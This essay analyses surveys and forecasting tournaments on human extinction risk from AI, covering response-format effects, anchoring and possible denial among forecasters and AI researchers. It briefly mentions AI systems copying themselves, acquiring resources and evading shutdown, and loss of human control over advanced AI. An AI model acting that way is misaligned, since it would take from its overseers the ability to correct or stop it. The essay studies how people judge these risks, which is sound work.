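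People disagreed widely about where extinction should rank. Its average rank was 5.3, with a standard deviation of 2.7, the highest of the eight goals. Random ranking would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.3, which means that many people put extinction near the top and many near the bottom. In the same sample, 66% called extinction within a century bad, 27% called it neither good nor bad, and 7% called it good.

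In an earlier survey of 185 Americans, Coleman and colleagues found that 63% agreed that reducing extinction risks should be society's "very highest priority". They then asked how likely extinction this century would have to be to justify that priority. The median answer was 30%, six times the respondents' median risk estimate of 5%. Among 143 participants in China, the corresponding figures were 40% and 15%.

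These required probabilities are hard to justify by counting deaths. Suppose a woman would make saving a city of a million people her top priority only if it would otherwise certainly be destroyed. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so a 1 in 8,000 chance of human extinction carries the same expected number of deaths. By her standard, preventing extinction should be her top priority once its probability reaches about 0.01%.

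Coleman and colleagues used this comparison in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first said how likely the destruction of such a city would have to be, then answered the question about humanity. Answering the city question first lowered the median probability required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which is still hundreds of times too high for anyone who counts only deaths. This is scope insensitivity, though it may have less to do with emotional numbing than with the difficulty of judging small probabilities.

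Lowering the requirement also had no detectable effect on priorities. Participants compared extinction with five other issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, the average was about −0.7 with or without a lesson in multiplying probabilities by losses. The two experiments took place two months apart and used nearly the same scale, but their untreated groups differed by 1.2 points, far more than the effect of either intervention. People's priorities may be hard to change by argument, but their answers also depend heavily on how a survey leads up to the question.

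Feeling powerless may also help explain the low priority. Most participants thought society could reduce the risk, but they rated how much typical citizens could do at only 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.8 for governments.

### Priority for AI risk

Polls about AI show the same contrast between questions asked alone and questions that make people choose. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of US voters agreed in July 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the public widely supports regulating AI but ranks it low compared with other issues. In an AP-NORC survey just before the November 2026 US midterms, voters put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

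In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore barely more likely than others to name AI as a top issue (roughly 7%, against 5% or 6%).

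The headline overstates this, because voters who name rent and health care may still care about other things. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Numbness, powerlessness, or a loose use of the word "likely" would each produce the same figures.

The dispute about the last step matters when a government must choose which danger to reduce. Suppose it can halve either a 1% chance that AI kills everyone or a 2% chance that a pandemic kills 80% of people. With 8 billion people alive, the first option prevents 40 million expected deaths and the second prevents 64 million. A minister who counts only present victims should choose to reduce the pandemic risk, while one who agrees with Parfit should choose to reduce the AI risk. Neither could justify ignoring AI, because 40 million expected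 deaths is an enormous number even without counting future generations.

None of this is a reason to raise or lower anyone's risk estimate, because a person's view of the last step is only about how bad extinction would be.

Coleman and colleagues' lesson in multiplying probabilities by losses took 10 to 15 minutes and used examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. It left priorities unchanged, but people who took it gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability of extinction this century, compared with 12% among those who did not. The examples of rare disasters may have lowered their estimates. Practising on such examples provides no evidence about AI, nuclear war or pandemics, so the lower estimate is no more credible.

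## The same risk asked as a percentage and as odds: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the organisers of a forecasting tournament changed how they asked about extinction risk, and estimates fell much further than they did after Coleman and colleagues' lesson. A group of college graduates first gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the same group was asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median was 1 in 15 million. This is a problem for the claim that fear or numbness distorts risk estimates, because a distorted estimate is one that differs from what the person would otherwise have said, and these people's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

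### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to learn how likely informed people thought various global catastrophes were, and whether those who disagreed could persuade each other. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, typically about events less than two years away. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

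*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with the institute's research director, an economist who helped design the tournament. Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw what the other groups had written and could revise once more. Participants typically spent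 dozens of hours on the tournament.

Paying people for accurate forecasts of whether humanity will survive until 2100 is difficult because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. They also rewarded participants for persuasive written arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

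The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A reader there pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that experts willing to debate existential risk with strangers for months were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore to high estimates.

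### Months of debate

Before any discussion, AI experts gave a median estimate of 6% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this narrowing, because news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts. The original report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), describes "minimal convergence" across the tournament as a whole.

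In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants' stubbornness is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, rather than weighing it impartially, on questions so distant that nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This psychological explanation is close to Gilovich's observation that people hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard, and it does not depend on fear of death.

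Participants offered more mundane explanations in the discussion of the announcement. Several complained about slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting so long for replies that they had forgotten their reasoning.

The institute tested whether more serious engagement would help. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but their estimates had hardly changed.

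They agreed about more than those figures suggest. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including a fall of half or more in the human population, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. People who cannot bear to think about the end of humanity would be unlikely to give such high estimates. A terror management theorist could reply that a danger several centuries away is easier to think about, since everyone in the project will be dead by then. But the sceptics also named evidence that would change their minds. If independent evaluators concluded by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, they expected their estimate to rise tenfold, to 1%.

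### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates and most from Britain or the United States. When they were asked for percentages, their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the institute need not have recruited specialists.

The organisers then asked the same people for probabilities in a different format. They showed participants ten events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for human extinction.

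| Median estimate by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, asked for odds after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the public's estimate of extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000. In a population of 8 billion, the expected deaths are:

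At 5%: 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000

At 1 in 15 million: 8,000,000,000 / 15,000,000 ≈ 530

A government that accepted the first figure would treat extinction as the world's most urgent problem, but if it accepted the second and counted only people alive today, it might reasonably spend more on road safety.

Anchoring could have influenced the answers to both versions. In the odds version, participants had just read that a baby has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president, and their median answer was similarly small. The percentage version had no such examples, but percentages run from 0 to 100, and people usually answer in whole numbers. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible may write 1% or 2% because no smaller number comes to mind.

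People may also have learned something about small numbers from the examples. Karger suspects that many people who say 2% have no clear sense of how it differs from 1 in 300,000. An estimate of 5% makes human extinction 15,000 times as likely as one person's death by lightning, and someone who noticed this might sincerely want to revise the estimate. But the odds of a death by lightning are not evidence about extinction, because a disaster that kills everyone could be much more likely than a freak accident that kills one particular person.

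The odds format may itself have affected the answers. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that people mostly see odds used for rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for uncertain ones, such as elections. To this reader, 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, though they are equal. A person who wants to express "possible but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 0.1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds.

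Some participants may have misread the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present numbers to the public, warns that people comparing such figures sometimes treat the larger X as the larger risk. Anyone who made this mistake and thought extinction likely could have written a very large X. The coin example should have made the mistake less common, but we can't tell from the medians alone how many people made it.

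The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. They also asked for percentages first, so participants who saw the same question again with a list of very unlikely events may have concluded that their first answer was too high. Another reader suggested an experiment to separate the main causes. One group would see the rare events with their chances written as percentages, and another would see odds for common events only, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The examples would be responsible if estimates fell sharply only in the first group, and the format would be responsible if they fell sharply only in the second.

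The institute tried part of this in a follow-up that removed the rarest events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number still listed, so the examples strongly affected at least their answers. Karger is unsure how to interpret these answers, since the participants may be bad at judging probabilities or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they mean only "very low", researchers who treat their numbers as measurements will overstate how precise they are.

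The same looseness can produce high numbers. Karger recalls a New York Times podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic and settled on about 15%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about extinction from AI by 2100 in an earlier American poll. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. This median is more than seven times the 2% in the institute's survey, though differences in samples and wording may account for much of the gap.

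Fear and numbness are both poor explanations for the drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million, because the same people answered both questions and both were about the same deaths. The result also shows how easily a researcher who used only one format could find a bias, either numbness in people who say 5% and do nothing about it or denial in people who say 1 in 15 million.

### Would experts have answered differently too?

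The tournament's participants gave percentages, so their estimates may also depend on the format. A reader of the announcement asked whether the high estimates of AI risk were "merely an anchoring bias artifact". An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the whole team. The employee said it had probably influenced the tournament less, because most experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters should be more comfortable with probabilities than the public.

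The reader accepted both points but replied that even a much smaller drop than the public's six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) could change which group was more worried. Suppose the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Both groups would be far less sensitive to the format than the public, as the employee expected. But the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the experts would be the less worried group. Nobody knows whether this would happen. In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters.

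The tournament's background material on AI included seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the experts' initial median was 6%. The experts may have anchored on these estimates, but many had probably read them years before and may have had good reasons to agree with them. Superforecasters saw the same material and started at 0.5%, so it didn't anchor everyone.

Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that seven of the 163 forecasts for extinction by AI were exactly zero, and that six of the seven came from superforecasters. A probability of zero means that no evidence could ever make the event credible. Grilo supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low". If so, even some people with excellent forecasting records on ordinary questions use very small numbers loosely.

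### Practising on lightning and bee stings

Because researchers cannot check anyone's estimate of extinction risk, the institute has begun a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, using rare events for which statistics exist. It tests whether some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. By September 2024, with a few hundred people's forecasts collected, some formats seemed to work better than others for low probabilities. Karger did not say which, and warned that the result might not hold up.

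In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host, how likely a person in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below 1 in a million. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

In this case, an example with very low odds raised the estimate and made it much more accurate. But lightning and stings both kill a few people by accident every year, so knowing about one helps people estimate the other. The odds of being killed by lightning can help someone express their belief about AI extinction as a number, but can't make that belief more accurate. A format that works well for stings might therefore anchor people's estimates of extinction risk.

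General advice on presenting risks does not settle which format to use either. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies, such as 3 people in 10,000, may work better than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But people disagree about whether the risk of extinction is below 1%, so a researcher who chose a format on this basis would be assuming part of the answer. The review also recommends giving the same figure in several formats. A survey could do this by converting each answer as the participant types it, so that someone who entered 5% would also see "1 in 20" and could revise the answer.

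*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a discussion of the institute's research plans, also proposes that participants first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The discussion also raises the question of whether estimates of very small risks tend to be too high or too low. If forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, it might seem cautious to treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. A commenter replied that people who believe 0.000001% are much more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse, because 0.001% already sounds like the most unlikely thing imaginable. If so, estimates of very small risks are usually too high. This is a reasonable guess, and the institute could test it on events like lightning. In September 2025, the institute still listed better methods for low-probability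 forecasts among its forthcoming work.

### Pessimism about asteroids

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. This could be rational, since advanced AI might help someone design a pathogen or might destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Clancy therefore looked at a question with no obvious connection to AI: the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact, a solar flare or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The most worried third of participants on AI put this chance at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third.

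Clancy concludes that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic. He thinks the experts are more likely to be biased, because pessimism is a reason to make a career of studying catastrophe, while optimists have no special reason to enter forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters who are too optimistic also lose points when things go badly, and experts don't necessarily get such feedback. The argument about who becomes an expert is sensible, but superforecasters' records consist mainly of ordinary events such as elections, and feedback on those may not correct a bias about supervolcanoes.

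General pessimism is also only one explanation of the fourteenfold difference. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile should expect more deaths from both eruptions and AI, since whether an eruption kills 10% of humanity depends partly on how well societies cope with failed harvests and broken trade. Karger suggests this kind of belief as a reason for the correlation. Habits with numbers would have a similar effect, because a person who rarely writes anything below 0.1% will give higher answers about asteroids, AI and other unlikely events than an equally calm person who is willing to write 0.0001%.

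Denial of death predicts the same pattern, because someone who avoids the thought of extinction should give low estimates for every cause of it. But optimism, confidence in institutions or a habit of giving very small numbers could also produce the correlation. The correlation does make explanations specific to AI less plausible, such as that technology companies have misled sceptics, since those companies have no stake in what people believe about asteroids.

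Clancy has another reason for trusting low estimates. Among superforecasters, the one-fifth who best predicted other participants' answers put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, while the one-fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that people who understand their opponents' arguments tend to see less risk. But people often assume that others think roughly as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone with a much higher one who made this assumption would predict the others badly, however well they understood the arguments. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how much risk other participants saw.

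### Scoring the short-run forecasts

A more direct test is to compare the groups' accuracy so far. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than the educated public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

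Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

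These errors don't show that the people with high estimates of AI risk were right, because faster progress is only one step in the argument for extinction. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the cost of clean hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Denial of death is an unconvincing explanation for errors about mathematics competitions, and it would not explain the hydrogen forecasts.

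Overall, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, whether from AI or from other causes. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. But the results give no support for discounting high or low estimates as the work of poor forecasters. Better evidence may come when more questions resolve in 2030, though the 22 people in the institute's follow-up project thought, on average, that the answer to even the most informative short-run question would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between them.

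### How far could a death reminder move an estimate?

The spread of the tournament's forecasts makes it possible to illustrate how much fear of death could matter. Grilo converted each forecast into a yearly risk. After excluding the zeros, the 5th percentile for extinction by AI was 0.00000121% a year and the 95th percentile was 0.593%. Over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, these become:

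1 − (1 − 0.0000000121)^78 ≈ 0.00000094, or about 1 in a million

1 − (1 − 0.00593)^78 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

The higher figure is about 390,000 times the lower one, a range of 5.6 orders of magnitude. In a bell curve, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation here is about 5.6 / 3.29 ≈ 1.7 orders of magnitude. Now suppose that a death reminder lowered these estimates by d = 0.37, the effect that Chen and colleagues recommend planning for in studies of mortality salience. The estimates would fall by a factor of

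10^(0.37 × 1.7) ≈ 4.3

An expert who would otherwise have said 3% would say 0.7%, and a superforecaster who would have said 0.38% would say about 0.09%.

This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that an effect found mostly in people's attitudes after a short writing task carries over to experts' estimates of extinction risk, which nobody has shown. With the Many Labs 4 estimate of d = 0.07, it lowers 3% only to about 2.3%. The forecasts don't follow a bell curve either. Their median is about 1%, much closer to the top of the range than to the bottom, so the calculation gives a factor of about two when based on the upper half of the forecasts and about eight when based on the lower half. If some of the spread comes from careless use of tiny numbers, the standard deviation is too large and the calculation exaggerates the effect of fear.

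A fourfold shift covers only about a ninth of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, measured in orders of magnitude. It is also far smaller than the 600,000-fold drop in the public's estimate for AI that followed the new format and examples. The superforecasters' and experts' medians differ by only about eightfold, so a fourfold shift could account for most of that gap, but only if fear lowered the superforecasters' estimates without changing the experts'.

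## What AI researchers say about extinction: the 2023 survey and those since

The experts in the forecasting tournament had agreed to spend months discussing catastrophe, which most of their colleagues would never do. In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in general about what they expected. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in 2022 in one of five leading conferences or a leading journal. It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

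The team wrote to every author whose email address it could find. To avoid attracting people with strong views about risk, it described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15% took part.

### Three questions about extinction

Three of the survey's questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or deadline they specified, and each participant saw only one, chosen at random. The last column of the table comes from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025.

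| Cause and deadline in the question | Participants | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The mean answer to the main question (first row) is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

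Loss of control is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity. A terrorist group could use an obedient AI system to design a virus, for example. Every extinction that follows from a loss of control is also one that AI advances have caused, so a coherent person's answers must satisfy

P(extinction through loss of control) ≤ P(extinction through AI advances)

Yet the median answer to the narrower question was higher, 10% against 5%. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per question, produced the same two medians. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should hold almost the same beliefs. In 2023 the gap between the two means, 3.2 percentage points, was about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

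The doubling of the median makes the inconsistency look worse than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. That share was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one, a difference of about four answers in every hundred.

The likely cause is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed scenario more probable than a general one that includes it. A question about losing control describes how the disaster happens, whereas people asked about "AI advances" have to imagine that for themselves.

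Another inconsistency appears in a question that all participants received. They imagined machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the main question. The answers should usually have been at least as high as those to the main question, because the worst outcome includes disasters other than extinction and the question assumes that the machines exist. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably encourages people to give each one some probability, which leaves less for the worst.

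The participants gave similarly inconsistent answers to questions that had nothing to do with death. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed these forecasts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and remarks that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when wording matters so much. The reanalysis leaves out the questions about good and bad outcomes, so it cannot test the extinction answers directly, but it is useful for comparison because it shows how the same researchers answer less frightening questions.

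### Looking for signs of avoidance

If some researchers cannot bear the thought of extinction and cope by denying it, their estimates should fall as the question becomes more vivid. Some would skip the question or write 0% to avoid thinking about it. Researchers whose income and reputation depend on AI would have an extra motive for denial, so they should give lower estimates than equally knowledgeable people with less to lose.

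The responses to different wordings show no sign of this. Researchers gave higher estimates when asked about a loss of control, which is more frightening and specific, and when asked about extinction directly rather than as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Adding a 100-year deadline, which brings the danger closer to people now alive, lowered the mean slightly, but a consistent respondent should also give a lower figure for a shorter period.

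None of these wordings is very vivid, however. They don't describe anyone dying, and the phrase about disempowerment lets people imagine humans living on without power. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the probability. Some participants mentioned other catastrophes in their comments. Someone who cannot think about everyone dying could therefore answer 10% while thinking about something else. A better test would ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, and give some participants a plain description and others a graphic one.

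About 95% of people who answered any of the survey answered one of the three extinction questions, and about 95% reached the end. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%. Only 73% of participants finished the 2022 survey, yet the medians were the same.

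Participants most often skipped the question of when AI would be able to replace AI researchers, though about 90% still answered it. They skipped it more often when they had to give the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% than when they were given the years and had to estimate the probabilities. Difficulty is therefore at least as good an explanation for the skipping as fear about the end of their own profession.

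Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering any questions. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some may have left because of that mention, but people abandon online surveys for many reasons, and no one knows how many of the 492 reached the third page.

Answers of 0% are more common. At least one participant in twenty gave 0%, or something very close to it, on the main question. The same researchers often gave 0% on other questions too. When asked for the chance that machines would be able to do all occupations within 50 years, at least 15% of them answered 0%. Many also gave answers of 100%. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, more than a quarter gave a 100% chance that AI would be able to replace shop assistants by 2073. Some people evidently use 0% and 100% to mean "very unlikely" and "very likely". The zeros for extinction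 could reflect denial, but they are no more common than we would expect from this habit.

AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but argues that this cannot explain a median of 5%. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. The argument is sensible, but by the same reasoning the graduates in the tournament's public survey should have stayed near 5% when asked for odds, and their median fell to 1 in 15 million. Nobody has tried the odds format on this larger group of researchers.

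### Careers and familiarity

On the extinction questions, researchers in universities and in companies both had a median of 5%. A company researcher usually has more money at stake, so this counts somewhat against self-interest. Seniority also had little effect on the probability of an extremely bad outcome. If researchers resist the thought that decades of their own work might be dangerous, as Yoshua Bengio said of himself, those with the most decades behind them should have given lower estimates. (Bengio was among the participants who agreed to be named.)

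These comparisons are weak because everyone in the survey had built a career on AI. The right comparison group would understand the technology equally well without depending on it, but such people are hard to find. AI safety researchers understand it, but their careers depend partly on its being dangerous. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also mentions that people who think the technology very dangerous may decide not to work on it. The survey would then miss them, which could lower its estimates even if no AI researcher were in denial.

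How much participants had thought about the subject mattered more. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about how machines smarter than people would affect society gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. The preprint also says that 71% of the first group put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. But it gives that group's median for the same outcome as 5%, which is impossible if 71% answered above 10%.

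Avoidance could explain the difference between 9% and 5%, since people who push the subject away would think about it less and rate the danger lower. Self-selection could also explain it, because someone who already finds the danger plausible has a reason to keep reading. Unfamiliarity is a third possible explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. A researcher who has never encountered an argument can be unmoved by it without any psychological defence. To separate the explanations, one could give the arguments to a random half of the researchers with little exposure to AI safety and see whether their estimates rose. Estimates should rise more among those who were merely unfamiliar with the subject than among those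 who were avoiding it.

About 55% of the researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Since the question did not specify whose concerns it meant, or which ones, this might be defensiveness or might equally be a fair judgment of the films and headlines through which most people hear about AI.

If denial grows as a danger approaches, it should have grown between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between them, and the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The share of researchers who put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome did fall, from 48% to 38%, but other answers suggest that denial was not the reason. The mean on the main extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. On the question with five outcomes, researchers moved away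 from both extremes, putting less probability on extremely good results too, which fear of death would not explain.

### What researchers would do about a 5% chance

Numbness would appear in how bad people think extinction would be or in what they do about it, and the survey provides less evidence on these. Participants rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But Grace and colleagues point out that their results cannot show whether participants were concerned about a development because they thought it was likely or because they thought it would be terrible.

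About 70% of participants wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. More than half said that getting advanced AI to do what people really want was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but participants did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other AI problems. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose something slower than the current pace and 38% chose something faster.

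A researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction could want faster progress without being numb to the risk, for example because they expect AI to cure most diseases. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 10%, twice that of an extremely bad one, and 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Whether faster progress is worth the risk depends on how one compares a better life for the living with the loss of everyone, including all future generations, and the survey had no question about that comparison.

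### The 85% who did not answer

The participants are only a small part of the profession, so the result depends on what the others would have said. The question with five outcomes is the best one for a calculation because Grace and colleagues report how many people answered above and below 5%. About 42% of participants put less than 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Let q be the share of non-respondents who would have done the same. The median for everyone falls below 5% once more than half of the whole group is below 5%, and the turning point is

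0.15 × 42% + 0.85 × q = 50%, so q ≈ 51%

A difference of about nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents would therefore bring the median under 5%. Conversely, about 38% of participants gave 10% or more, and the median would rise to 10% if 52% of non-respondents would have done the same.

A larger shift in the median would require non-respondents to differ more from participants. On the main extinction question, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, probably from 1% to 20%, so about a quarter of participants answered 1% or less. For the true median to be as low as 1%, about 54% of non-respondents would have to give answers of 1% or less, more than double the participants' share.

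In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI down. AI Impacts takes this to suggest that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, and thinks even this figure is too high. If these objectors made up a tenth of non-respondents and would all answer below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the participants, then 47% of the whole group would be below 5% and the median would not change. The median would drop if objectors made up about 16% of non-respondents, which is close to their 17% share of the 12 replies. Twelve replies are too few to rule out either case.

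The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. People in Asia were slightly less likely than average to respond, and participants who had studied there gave a higher median estimate of extinction risk, 10%. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would raise the overall estimate a little. These comparisons would not show whether respondents and non-respondents with the same job, record and nationality held different opinions.

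AI Impacts has a better answer to the suspicion that worried researchers inflated the result. The median was still 5% among participants who had given the social impacts of such machines little or no thought. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their views on it. But the result could still be inflated if sceptics recognised the organisation and deleted the invitation.

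The invitation mentioned neither death nor risk, so a wish to avoid thinking about death is not an obvious reason for ignoring it. Some people may have guessed that the survey would raise these topics, since the message linked to earlier surveys, but being busy is a simpler reason for a researcher to ignore a stranger's email.

### Estimates from 2026

The 2023 survey shows what researchers thought three years ago. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon". A later survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was about 50% larger than the 2023 survey, but AI Impacts put its response rate at 4%. Individual researchers have since warned publicly, but the views of those who choose to speak out don't show what the rest of the profession thinks.

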